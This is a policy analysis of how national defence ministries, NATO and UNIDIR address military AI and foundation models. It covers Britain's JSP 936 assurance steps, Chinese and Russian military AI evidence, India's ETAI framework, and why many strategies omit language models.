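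Using a French supplier removes some of the worries about a foreign kill switch. But the most capable models come from American companies, so French forces may have to accept weaker ones. A supplier's nationality also has no bearing on whether its model works. Grantland and colleagues see a danger of over-reliance on decision-support systems, especially where France has not clearly specified standards for testing, audit and oversight. They draw largely on press reports and company announcements, which would rarely include internal test rules, so their concern should be treated more as a question for AMIAD than as a finding.

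### NATO

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO released a revised version of the strategy on 10 July 2024, during its Washington summit.

NATO revised its AI strategy mainly because of generative AI. NATO (2024) said the revision took account of recent advances such as generative AI and "AI-enabled information tools". *NATO Updates AI Strategy to Address Emerging Challenges and Leverage Opportunities* (Werner, 2024) points to the rapid progress of systems that produce complex text, code and realistic images and audio. Much of what NATO added concerns the use of such systems against its members. *Nato unveils new AI strategy amid rising security concerns* (Army Technology, 2024) notes that the alliance had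 not explicitly named AI-enabled disinformation as a concern before. The revision also covers the risk of gender-based violence in information operations.

The other priorities continue the work of 2021. They include applying the six principles, making the allies' AI systems work together and cooperating more closely with industry and universities. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) described generative AI as a top priority of the revision but found few details in the official summary, all that NATO published that day.

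In late 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, with British support. Such a standard would help a Danish unit trust British software, for example, but it would do little to help a Russian officer learn whether NATO's software might misread an exercise, because opponents would have to share information for that.

### Other allies

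Germany, the Netherlands and Canada share NATO's principles and have also published their own documents on AI. The German army's development office published a paper on AI in land forces in 2019, before language models came into wide use. The Dutch defence ministry's data science and AI strategy covers 2023 to 2027. Canada's defence department issued an AI strategy in 2024 that aims to make it "AI-enabled" by 2030.

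Japan and South Korea hope AI will ease a shortage of people, an aim that plays a smaller part in the British texts. Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. It chose seven fields, including target detection, command and control, and cyber security, and acknowledged that AI can make mistakes and carry biases. South Korea's Defence Innovation 4.0 plan of 2023 relies on AI and uncrewed systems partly because the country will have fewer young men to conscript.

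Australia works on AI with Britain and the United States through the AUKUS partnership, and Japan is developing a combat aircraft with Britain and Italy. Britain's investment plan treats AI as central to both programmes. In joint projects, one country's software may have to satisfy another country's rules. Britain has published its rules in unusual detail.

### JSP 936 from proposal to fielding

The British Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Part 1 is the directive and Part 2 is guidance. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. The rules apply to everything from office software to weapons, provided the system serves a specific defence need.

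Take an imaginary case, in which an army headquarters wants a language model that drafts several plans for a commander to choose from.

1. **Need and responsibility.** The project team checks that the tool falls under the directive, which names software for developing courses of action as an example. They take legal advice and identify their organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to ensure that its AI projects have proper assurance. They also weigh AI against existing methods. If the risk is major or worse, they should record why AI is still the better choice.
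2. **Risk rating and approval.** The team rates the ethical risk as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, according to its likelihood and impact. The organisation itself can approve a minor or moderate risk. A major one goes to a ministry-wide body such as the investment committee, and a severe or critical one to the second permanent secretary, who is among the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.
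3. **Operating conditions.** The team defines the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the planning tool, these might be the size of the unit, the type of terrain and the format of the intelligence reports. The team also sets performance targets, analyses hazards and decides which tasks stay with people.
4. **Evidence from the developer.** The supplier has to demonstrate that it is competent to build such a product. Developers must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for independent verification, and must document where the data came from.
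5. **Testing.** Testers check the tool across its whole domain, including the boundaries and realistic rare cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when it receives something outside the domain, such as a report in an unknown format.
6. **Handover.** When the tool passes from the developers to the headquarters, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Users need training in what the tool can't do.
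7. **Use.** Staff monitor the tool's performance and whether conditions still match the domain. If it behaves unacceptably, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Every year the organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check.

The rating in the second step determines who reviews the project. It measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards will therefore give its project a lower rating, and someone more junior will decide whether to approve it. As a partial remedy, the directive singles out AI that contributes to the use of force and "novel and contentious" applications for special attention. The ministry's AI policy unit must also be told about a project when its ethical risk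 is high enough.

The directive is also less strict than its many uses of "must" suggest. In a cover note, the Ministry of Defence calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. A team that cannot comply has to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) reports that its organisations have nominated the senior officers on whom the system depends.

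### Where the directive fits foundation models badly

The ministry's JSP 936 covers language models used in personnel work, warns that "credibly incorrect" answers may mislead operators, and mentions how much energy the models consume. But its sequence of steps suits a system that someone specifies, builds, tests and then leaves mostly unchanged. A general model that a company sells to thousands of customers and changes at will does not follow that sequence.

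Suppose that the supplier replaces the model behind the planning tool six months after the tests. Under the directive, the ministry must then have both existing and new behaviour tested, to check that the tool has not become worse at something it used to do well. The supplier has to announce the change, keep the old version running or hand over test results only if its contract requires it. CSIS found that the directive's requirements for monitoring and continuing assurance had not yet become specific contract terms. In the worst case, the headquarters would go on using a tool whose test certificate describes a different model.

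Frequent updates make this harder. In the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which models scored about 9% when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released the day before the speech, scored almost 60%, ten percentage points above the previous best. Commanders would not want to wait a year for an improvement of that size, but the ministry would still have to retest the planning tool.

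CSIS proposes a shorter procedure for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task, while a new architecture or a new field of use would still require the full procedure. The European Defence Agency had observed in 2025 that military AI needs updates faster than full qualification allows. The proposal is sensible for an image classifier that the ministry controls. With a commercial language model, however, the customer often cannot see what the supplier changed, and a minor adjustment in training can affect many unrelated tasks. The ministry would have to run its own tests to find out whether an update was routine, and the shorter procedure is meant to avoid that work.

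The operational design domain is a second weak point. An engineer can describe a classifier's domain fairly completely by listing sensors, altitudes, weather and vehicle types, but a language model accepts any text a user types. The team can make testing manageable by restricting the planning tool to fixed forms and a few tasks, though this removes part of what made the model attractive. Without these limits, the tests cover only a small sample of what users will do with the tool.

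Training data presents a similar difficulty. The directive requires assured and documented provenance for all data used to train and test the AI, including data from third parties. Developers of frontier models train them on enormous collections of text and do not normally give customers a complete account of it. The preceding passage of the directive is more lenient on commercial software in general, allowing suppliers to offer "compelling arguments" that confidence remains justified. Readers could therefore exclude nearly every frontier model under the provenance rule or admit most of them under the rule for commercial software.

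The directive exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot as long as the resulting material carries little risk. The same program can summarise a canteen survey or draft advice on a deployment, so the exemption depends on how it is used each time. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the ministry leaves individual staff to check AI-generated information. Without central records, the ministry can hardly know how often these tools contribute to work that would count as risky under the directive.

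### Whether such rules slow adoption

Cost and a shortage of skilled staff are two arguments against extensive AI assurance. Officials conceded in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance. Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025 that the ministry lacked AI staff and that AI expertise had limited influence on what it bought. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) reviews the practical challenges of applying JSP 936.

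Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average, so a few months of testing added little to the total. Under the new route, testing could easily become the longest part of the process, and an adversary that skipped it would have the newer model while the ministry was still testing.

The ministry takes the opposite view in JSP 936, arguing that teams which consider ethics early find obstacles before they become expensive, and that a shared approach to assurance removes hesitation and lets decision-makers move faster. The ministry has an interest in defending its own directive, but the American paper *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lends the argument some support. It attributes slow adoption in the US Department of Defense to uncertainty about development,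 testing, assurance, acquisition and requirements. If officials hesitate because they do not know how much evidence is enough, a rule will speed them up if it makes this clear, but CSIS is still asking the ministry to publish what counts as adequate assurance at each level of risk.

Fielding a system that fails can also do harm. Cole and Wilkinson cite an American strike on a school in the Iran war. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and human oversight did not catch the error. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses military AI, and they warn that rapid investment without these measures could undermine the security it is meant to provide. Such a disaster would probably delay adoption longer than testing would.

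As with the American 30-day target, the case for thorough testing is stronger for systems used in a crisis than for office tools. JSP 936 already allows for this by scaling the effort to the risk. Neither the directive nor the June letter gives figures on how many projects assurance has delayed or rescued, so the size of either effect is a matter of opinion.

Much depends on how quickly the Ministry of Defence can test models. In *Launching the AI Model Arena*, its Defence AI Centre announced a pilot platform, developed with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, where suppliers can try out their models on defence tasks. CSIS wants the arena to become permanent and to feed its results into the monitoring of systems in service. A standing set of tests for, say, 50 planning problems could show within days whether a new model does worse than the old one. While the arena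 remains a pilot, the same few specialists will have to test the new models that Knighton wants every six months and retest those already in use.

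## How China, Russia, India and countries writing a first strategy treat AI

China and Russia publish far less about military AI than Britain or the United States do. Most of what outsiders know about their military AI comes from tenders, trade shows and journalists, and in Russia's case also from the war in Ukraine. India has set up public institutions for defence AI and has a framework for testing it. Many other governments are still writing their first strategy, often with very few people who know the subject.

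### China's official texts

Chinese military writers describe modernisation as three overlapping processes. Mechanisation gives the forces tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatization" networks these so commanders share one picture of the battle and can direct weapons precisely. "Intelligentization" adds AI that interprets this picture, proposes decisions and controls uncrewed weapons. The writers argue that in intelligentized warfare, the side whose software analyses the situation and makes decisions faster will win, even against an enemy with similar weapons.

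The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet issued in July 2017, aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It mostly concerns industry, research and public services. A short passage on "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and defence work, calls for AI in command decisions, wargaming and military equipment. The plan reliably shows what the leadership wanted, because ministries and provinces had to act on it, but it contains no evidence of what the armed forces have.

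In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also admitted that its forces had not finished mechanising and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Beijing writes white papers partly for foreign readers, and admitting weakness both reassures them and justifies more spending at home. In his October 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, President Xi Jinping called more directly for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Officers learn from a congress report what their superiors will expect, so it is better evidence of priorities than a white paper.

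China published two more relevant white papers in 2025. The May paper, on national security, covers subjects from political stability to the economy and treats AI as one of many fields with new risks for the state to manage. The November paper, on arms control, deals with military AI directly. It urges all countries, especially the major powers, to be prudent in using AI for military purposes, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage.

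In its arms control paper, China calls for restraint in the same field where the party has asked its own forces to hurry. The call may still be sincere, since a government that expects its rivals to stay ahead has good reason to want limits on everyone. The paper is good evidence of China's negotiating position, but foreign planners need other sources to learn what the Chinese military intends to buy.

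### DeepSeek, tenders and outside estimates

The 2017 and 2019 texts are older than ChatGPT, so they could hardly have covered today's language models. Procurement records are more informative about these. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, and only one mentioning Qwen, the rival models from Alibaba. Officers write tenders for suppliers, not to impress foreigners, so the tenders are fairly reliable evidence of what a unit wants, but they don't show whether anyone delivered the product or whether it worked. A dozen is also a minimum, because journalists see only the notices that remain public.

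Company announcements are weaker evidence. Grantland and colleagues report that the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous combat vehicle in early 2025 that runs on DeepSeek. That could mean the model plans the vehicle's route, or only that it turns an operator's sentence into a command for other software. Norinco also had a commercial incentive to mention DeepSeek, the country's most famous AI company.

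Researchers' own results need similar caution. A team with funding from the Chinese military announced that its AI had designed warships' electrical systems with "100 per cent" accuracy and was ready for engineering use, but that figure depends on which tasks the team chose and who checked the answers. Other Chinese engineers are training AI to coordinate attacks by dozens of machines, including airborne drones and four-legged "robot wolves". Grantland and colleagues consider swarms a particular strength of Chinese military AI but note that these systems have never been used in combat.

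For an overall estimate, they quote an April 2020 Brookings paper, which found that nobody could assess the maturity of China's military AI "with high confidence". The warning about uncertainty is still sensible, but the paper can't be evidence about a vehicle that Norinco presented five years later.

Estimates of China's computing power also need care. American export controls have forced Chinese defence firms to use older chips. Grantland and colleagues call this bottleneck "clearly transient", citing a forecast that China would bring 70 per cent of the semiconductor value chain into the country by 2028. But that figure covers the whole value chain, so it is a poor measure of China's capacity to make the most advanced chips, which matter most for training frontier models. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so the controls probably do more to slow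 the development of the next Chinese model than to stop military headquarters from using the current one.

Chinese forces can also use DeepSeek's models without the kind of dispute that the Pentagon had with Anthropic. DeepSeek publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a military unit can download a model and run it on its own computers without a contract. DeepSeek cannot then withdraw the model, and foreigners cannot find the rules for its use in a contract or usage policy. If the Chinese forces have such rules, they are most likely in internal regulations.

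### Russia's doctrine and its battlefield software

Russia's published doctrine contains little about AI. The military doctrine of 2014 lists drones and robotic weapons among the features of modern war but has no programme for AI. The national AI strategy of 2019 is mainly about the economy, science and public services. The revised version that President Vladimir Putin approved in February 2024 is also largely civilian, but it defines large generative models and large foundation models. In 2022 the defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, which Russian diplomats have described at the United Nations.

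The war in Ukraine has changed Russian practice more than any of these texts. Western armed forces have long tried to build "network-centric" command, in which one large system connects all sensors, headquarters and weapons. Drawing largely on a CSIS analysis, Grantland and colleagues describe how Russia has moved towards separate programs that each do one job. Three of them cover most of the work of an artillery strike:

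1. Glaz takes the video from a reconnaissance drone and extracts the precise coordinates of what the drone sees.
2. Groza calculates the range and the firing data for the guns.
3. ZOV Maps shows units in the field the terrain, their own position and the current situation.

The programs shorten the time between seeing a target and shelling it. They run alongside cheap commercial drones and open-source software, so a unit can adopt them without waiting for a national network. It isn't clear that all three count as AI. Calculating firing data from known coordinates is ordinary ballistics, which computers did long before machine learning. Counting every such program as AI will overstate how much AI Russia uses.

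Russia's data may prove more important than its programs. In 2025 it began collecting video, telemetry, strike results and records of individual drone operators' performance on a large scale. Developers can use this data to train software that recognises targets or recommends tactics, and few countries have anything comparable. The data also covers drone operations, which account for an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the war.

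Russia still has serious weaknesses. Its officials have admitted that it is one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in bringing drones into command and control. Officials may exaggerate such a gap to get more money, but the admission is more credible than a boast would be. Sanctions also limit Russia's access to advanced chips. Grantland and colleagues expect Russia to turn next to software that processes the language in intelligence reports, intercepted messages and staff paperwork. Large language models are the obvious tool for this, but the prediction is not evidence that Russian headquarters already use them.

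### India's defence AI bodies and its test of trustworthiness

Indian planners see AI as a way to cope with China and Pakistan at the same time, since both neighbours appear to be adding it to surveillance, cyber operations and combat systems. They mainly hope AI will improve intelligence and command. Replacing soldiers matters less to them than to Japan or South Korea.

In 2018, an Indian defence ministry task force drew up an AI road map for the armed forces, the state's defence research organisation, public arms companies and private firms. The ministry then created the Defence AI Council, which is under the defence minister and gives general direction, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which manages projects. It set aside one billion rupees a year, about $12 million, for AI projects in the forces, which is little for such a large military, though the services can also pay for AI from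 their other budgets. Grantland and colleagues report more than a hundred projects in surveillance, cyber security, robotics, logistics and command, many of them already in use. This count can mislead because it gives a program that predicts when a truck needs repair the same weight as one that ranks targets.

In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. It gives developers and evaluators criteria under five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The principles apply to any kind of AI, including language models, and resemble those of Britain and NATO. The British directive is more demanding, mainly because it attaches approvals and duties to its principles.

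Senior Indian officers have argued that the armed forces should test AI as rigorously as conventional weapons and that commanders remain responsible for lethal decisions. India reportedly used AI in its four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 to combine data from many sensors, analyse electronic signals, predict where targets would be and rank threats. Some of the processing took place close to the front, so it continued when communications were poor. These were decision-support systems, and people still ordered the strikes.

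Indian accounts of the conflict present AI as improving awareness and making operations more controlled. Participants in UNIDIR's 2025 consultations said that AI had helped to accelerate the recent escalation in South Asia, and that the escalation showed how conventional fighting could lead towards nuclear use. Both views may be right, because software that helps one side understand the situation better and faster also gives the other side less time to respond. But neither view includes a case in which a particular AI output changed a decision, and the Indian accounts come from a party to the conflict.

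### UNIDIR's regional consultations of 2025

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five regional meetings in 2025 to prepare for the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the discussions. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises what the governments said, mostly without naming them. Companies, academics and civil society groups joined some of the sessions, including an exercise on buying and using AI in a fictional crisis.

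| Region | Place and date | What participants stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | Little representation of the Pacific Islands, scarce funding, and not always a sense of urgency |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | Demand for rapid development because of the war in Ukraine, and doubts that regulation must slow innovation |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | Nuclear escalation and human control |
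| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | The spread of AI to armed groups, and a shortage of local data |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Disaster relief and other work outside combat, and a focus on risks |

Governments across the regions hoped for many of the same gains from AI, including faster decisions, analysis of large amounts of intelligence, and more efficient logistics and personnel management. Some thought sufficiently reliable systems could help commanders obey the law of war, for instance by distinguishing civilians from soldiers in images. Others hoped AI would spot early signs of violence against peacekeepers or make up for a shortage of recruits in ageing societies.

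Several Latin American and Caribbean governments objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity" in a discussion about responsible AI. Several participants pointed out that the region has no wars between states and that its militaries do work such as building airports and protecting infrastructure. The objection makes sense, because AI that forecasts floods is more useful to such militaries than AI that finds targets faster.

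The risks varied more by region. African governments worried most about insurgents and other armed groups using AI for propaganda, finance and logistics as well as attacks. In Islamabad, several governments were deeply concerned about AI in nuclear command and about fast conventional escalation between nuclear powers. Participants in several regions considered civil wars and armed groups a greater danger than war between states. For them, a hotline to a neighbouring government would solve only part of the problem, because it would not connect them with insurgents.

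#### How many policies exist

Afina lists eight national AI strategies that participants in the consultations mentioned, from Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam. Some of these are general strategies that may apply to military uses, so the list is not a count of defence AI strategies, and the consultations produced no such total. Other governments cover AI in a national security strategy or defence plan, and several said they were writing a military AI doctrine or a first strategy. Afina found considerable progress since the previous consultations in early 2024.

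Conference participants did discuss foundation models. One example of good practice was a defence ministry's use of its own large language models, with strict protocols and restricted access. Several governments called the risks of agentic AI and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) a national priority. The 2023 workshop's judgement is therefore too harsh if it means that officials outside the major powers had not thought about such models by 2025. It is more accurate about published policy, because discussing a risk at a conference does not oblige a ministry to act.

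#### Planning without enough staff, data or computing

Most governments writing a first strategy expected to buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it, so purchasing is the most important thing for them to plan, and also the hardest. A ministry without specialists cannot easily judge a supplier's test results. Without local data, it cannot check whether a system trained on foreign faces, languages or terrain works in its own country. If it also lacks computing power, it may have to depend on the supplier to run the system, and could lose access to it in a political dispute.

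As remedies, participants wanted governments to test the systems they buy, or at least approve the testing. They also wanted contracts that oblige developers to pass on knowledge after the sale, more maintenance at home, and an international guideline on what information a buyer should demand. The guideline would probably help the poorest ministries most, since a standard list of questions costs almost nothing to use, but they would still need someone competent to assess the answers.

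In Kenya, the problem has continued even though the country has a strategy. A study of its defence forces in UNIDIR's *AISE26 Posters Presentations* (2026) found that AI had improved decision-making by giving staff a better view of the situation and reducing human error. But poor training, patchy computer infrastructure, tight budgets, weak coordination between departments and slow policy updates still held the forces back. A poster offers only brief evidence, but these problems match what governments reported at the regional meetings.

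Governments told Afina that a national strategy would help them identify what they lacked and assign money to it, but writing a good strategy itself takes experts and money. Some had hoped for outside help but noted that rich countries were cutting international aid. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the outcome document of the summit in Spain, stresses the importance of helping regions develop their own policies and guidelines, but neither China nor the United States endorsed it.

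### UNIDIR's guidelines for a national strategy

UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, from October 2024, are also meant to make writing a strategy easier. They are based on a review of existing strategies and discussions with governments from all five UN regional groups. According to the draft, only a handful of national AI strategies at that time had a section on security and defence, and even fewer dealt only with that subject.

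The draft divides the work into 19 steps, which fall into four stages:

1. **Aims (steps 1–4).** The government decides what it wants from AI, sets measurable objectives and desired outcomes, and defines which uses the strategy covers. Each objective needs a timetable, someone responsible and a way to measure progress.
2. **People (steps 5–7).** It divides responsibilities between the armed forces, ministries, police and intelligence agencies, and then consults them as well as companies, academics and civil society.
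3. **Assessments (steps 8–15).** It studies eight subjects in turn: international politics, domestic politics, existing AI rules, international law, ethics, technical standards, the risks of AI and other security risks.
4. **Text (steps 16–19).** A group from several agencies drafts the strategy. The government decides whether to publish it, keep it secret or release a shortened version, has it reviewed and formally adopts it.

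The draft recommends that, after adopting a strategy, a country appoint a lead agency, write an action plan with a budget, set up an oversight body and hold regular reviews. Its second part covers the strategy's content in twelve areas, including data, machine learning, arms sales, staff, law, ethics, critical infrastructure and emergencies. For example, it recommends an emergency response team for AI incidents, like the teams many countries have for cyber attacks, and a system for recording what went wrong.

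The order of steps in UNIDIR's guidelines is sensible for a ministry that might otherwise start with purchases. But a government that followed it exactly would set its objectives twelve steps before assessing the risks of AI, and would make a detailed budget only after adopting the strategy. A country with little money should probably assess the risks and make the budget much earlier. UNIDIR presents the guidelines as considerations rather than requirements, and a strategy as something governments improve over time.

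A more serious difficulty is that the full programme requires many people. Besides the drafting group and the lead agency, the draft suggests a working group on geopolitics, an oversight body, a licensing body for sales to private buyers, an independent body for technology transfers and the emergency team. A large defence ministry could staff all of these, but a small one might have to put the same three experts on every body, and then the oversight would not be independent. For such a country, the most useful part is therefore UNIDIR's advice to treat a first strategy as a necessary start and not to seek perfection. The draft would be more useful if it marked which five or six steps a ministry should take first.

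Grantland and colleagues used the draft to assess Britain's 2022 strategy, which they criticise for leaving roles unclear. Britain assigned many of those roles two years later in JSP 936, so the criticism holds for the strategy but not for British policy as a whole.

#### Whether the guidelines cover foundation models

UNIDIR's 2024 draft does not mention foundation models, generative AI or language models, although it came out almost two years after ChatGPT. It does recommend three things that a ministry would need if it wanted to run a downloaded language model: local acceptance tests for products that a supplier did not tailor to the buyer, a policy on open-source AI, and clear responsibility where nobody can explain a system's output.

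The draft also recommends cleaning and regularly updating data sets, setting benchmarks for their quality and considering a national repository of approved ones. This advice assumes that the government can inspect and choose the training data. It can do so for an image classifier that a ministry commissions, but commercial language models make this difficult, as they do under the British directive, and a small country has even less power than Britain to make a supplier cooperate.

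UNIDIR planned to finish its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) by the end of 2024, but published the final version on 19 October 2026. UNIDIR describes the final guidelines as covering key technical, legal and political considerations, without singling out any type of AI. Less than three weeks later, it released *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), a separate paper that examines what AI agents can do, what risks they pose to international peace and how governments could strengthen safeguards. A ministry that began its strategy with the 2024 draft may well have finished before either text was available.

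## Why many defence documents leave out foundation models

### The claim of August 2023 and its support

Shoker and colleagues make their claim about governments in two sentences of their introduction, each with one footnote. They first write that defence strategies "now routinely address" the risks and opportunities of AI, and that some governments and think tanks explicitly call for confidence-building measures. They then write that most governments had "not fully grappled with the implications of military AI, much less foundation models", and name Britain's Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023 as the "notable exception".

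The footnote on confidence-building measures cites *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress. The commissioners recommend discussing AI and crisis stability with Russia in an existing dialogue and creating a similar dialogue with China. They say these talks "could also plant the seeds" of a later dialogue on confidence-building measures, though only for AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. They are firmer about nuclear weapons. They want Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise their use, and to press Russia and China to do the same.

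An advisory commission is neither a government nor a think tank, so the footnote does not fully support the sentence. The claim about think tanks is still correct, because CNAS (2021), a research institute in Washington, proposed confidence-building measures for military AI two and a half years before the workshop published its proceedings.

The other footnote cites a single page of the British review, which has one paragraph on foundation models, prompted by ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In it, the UK government promises a taskforce that will build up "sovereign capability", report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and propose investments to benefit "our society and economy". The paragraph doesn't mention military use. A month later, ministers announced the taskforce's funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They intended the money for computing infrastructure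 and public service procurement, and planned the first trials in public services.

The British exception therefore rests on a civilian programme included in a security document. Britain had not done serious work on military use in March 2023, so it is an exception only if including such a programme counts as addressing the subject. By that standard, the United States did at least as much when it formed Task Force Lima to study military uses of generative AI, in the same month that the workshop published its claim.

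The proceedings do not count the documents or list the governments. The claim about "most governments" is probably true because many governments may have had no AI policy of any kind. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) cites an OECD count of more than 930 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, which is well under half of the world's states. The claim is more interesting when applied to governments that do publish on defence and AI.

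### What fourteen documents contain

The documents below range from broad statements such as the Department of War's *National Defense Strategy* to internal rules such as Britain's JSP 936. The first eight mention foundation models or a closely related term, and the last six do not.

| Document | Date | Term | Duties or money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, Integrated Review Refresh | March 2023 | Foundation models | £100 million, for civilian use |
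| Russia, revised national AI strategy | February 2024 | Large foundation models | A definition, in a largely civilian text |
| NATO, revised AI strategy | July 2024 | Generative AI | Priorities that members carry out themselves |
| United States, presidential memorandum | October 2024 | Frontier models | Minimum practices in an accompanying framework; standing now doubtful |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | November 2024 | Large language models | Compulsory duties |
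| Department of War, AI strategy | January 2026 | Frontier AI models | Deadlines and named offices; no sum |
| Ministry of Defence, leaders' letter | June 2026 | Frontier AI models | Aims without deadlines |
| Britain, Defence Investment Plan | 2026 | "Transformational" and agentic AI | £100 million for Project FRONTIER and related work |
| China, AI development plan | July 2017 | AI | Tasks for ministries and provinces |
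| UK government, Defence AI Strategy | 2022 | AI, including language processing | Objectives |
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Reviews and tests of weapons |
| United States, data and AI strategy | November 2023 | AI | No separate rules for language models |
| India, ETAI framework | October 2024 | AI of any kind | Criteria for evaluators |
| Department of War, National Defense Strategy | January 2026 | AI, once | None for military use |

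Only one of the four documents published before the workshop's proceedings, the British review, mentions foundation models. Seven of the ten later ones do, if the Defence Investment Plan's undefined "Transformational AI" counts. That is a large change, but the proportions can't be applied to the rest of the world, because ten of the fourteen documents are American or British and these two governments publish far more than most.

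Only four of the documents came with duties or money for the military use of foundation models. These are the 2024 memorandum, JSP 936, Hegseth's AI strategy and the Defence Investment Plan.

The 2023 claim is out of date for the AI strategies and internal rules of the American and British defence ministries, and partly out of date for NATO. It still holds for the latest American general defence strategy, the main American directive on autonomous weapons, Russia's military doctrine, China's 2017 plan and the draft guidelines that UNIDIR offered governments in 2024.

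More of the claim holds if "implications" is read more strictly. Shoker and colleagues were writing about accidents, the spread of weapons and escalation between states. JSP 936 deals with failures of British systems in British use, while Hegseth wants speed. A ministry can receive every new model within 30 days without knowing how the models would affect a crisis. The British leaders come closest to addressing the risks Shoker and colleagues describe, with their promised study of AI and deterrence.

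### Slow renewal

American administrations have published a general defence review about every four years since 1993, according to CSIS, while developers release new models every few months. A strategy can therefore be out of date for most of its life. The models also took time to reach classified networks. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud for the American government. An official drafting a strategy in 2023 could reasonably have thought there was no hurry to include foundation models.

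If timing alone explained the omissions, each document would include foundation models at its next renewal, and several did. In the cover note to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence refers to the "rapid advancements" of 2023. NATO revised its strategy partly because of generative AI. AI strategies can also appear much more often than general ones. Patrick Tucker, a journalist cited by Forecast International, counts Hegseth's AI strategy as the department's third in as little as four years.

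The National Defense Strategy of 23 January 2026 leaves out foundation models, but its timing is unlikely to be the reason. Hegseth's department published it more than three years after ChatGPT came out and two weeks after he ordered frontier models for three million staff, so the department must have known about them. India's ETAI framework and UNIDIR's draft, both from October 2024, were also late enough to single out language models. Slow renewal of defence documents explains most omissions before 2023 but few of the later ones.

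In their June letter, the leaders of Britain's Ministry of Defence promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with an implementation plan from each part of the ministry. They already write about frontier models, so if the forthcoming document omits them, timing could hardly be the reason.

### Leaving technology to other documents

A general strategy has to cover wars, alliances, budgets and recruitment, so it may leave technology to specialist documents. That would explain the contrast between the two American documents of January 2026. The general strategy covers Greenland and the Panama Canal, but according to DefenseScoop it mentions AI in only one sentence, as one of the advances that should help the arms industry produce more.

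Earlier American strategies mentioned technology far more often. DefenseScoop counted more than 70 references to it in the 2022 strategy and more than 20 in the 2018 strategy, but only one in the 2026 strategy. The 2026 strategy also no longer mentions hypersonic weapons, quantum technology or directed energy. Its omission of foundation models is a small part of a broader, apparently deliberate omission of technology.

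Stacie Pettyjohn, director of the defence programme at CNAS, told DefenseScoop that the choice matters because the strategy sets priorities, which then drive investment. This worry is generally reasonable but less convincing for AI, because Hegseth had already set the priorities in his memo.

Governments can cover frigates and AI programmes in one document, as Britain does in its Defence Investment Plan, which has a budget for each. The practice of dividing subjects between documents would not explain the omission at all if a government's forces used foundation models but neither its general strategy nor any ministry document dealt with them. Secrecy makes such a case hard to prove.

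### Rules written for weapons

Diplomats and ethicists were discussing autonomous weapons long before chatbots became a concern, and that earlier debate shaped the defence documents. In April 2021, for example, the ethics committee of France's armed forces ministry gave its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. It advised further research, partly so that France could defend itself against such weapons. The committee's question did not cover software that drafts campaign plans.

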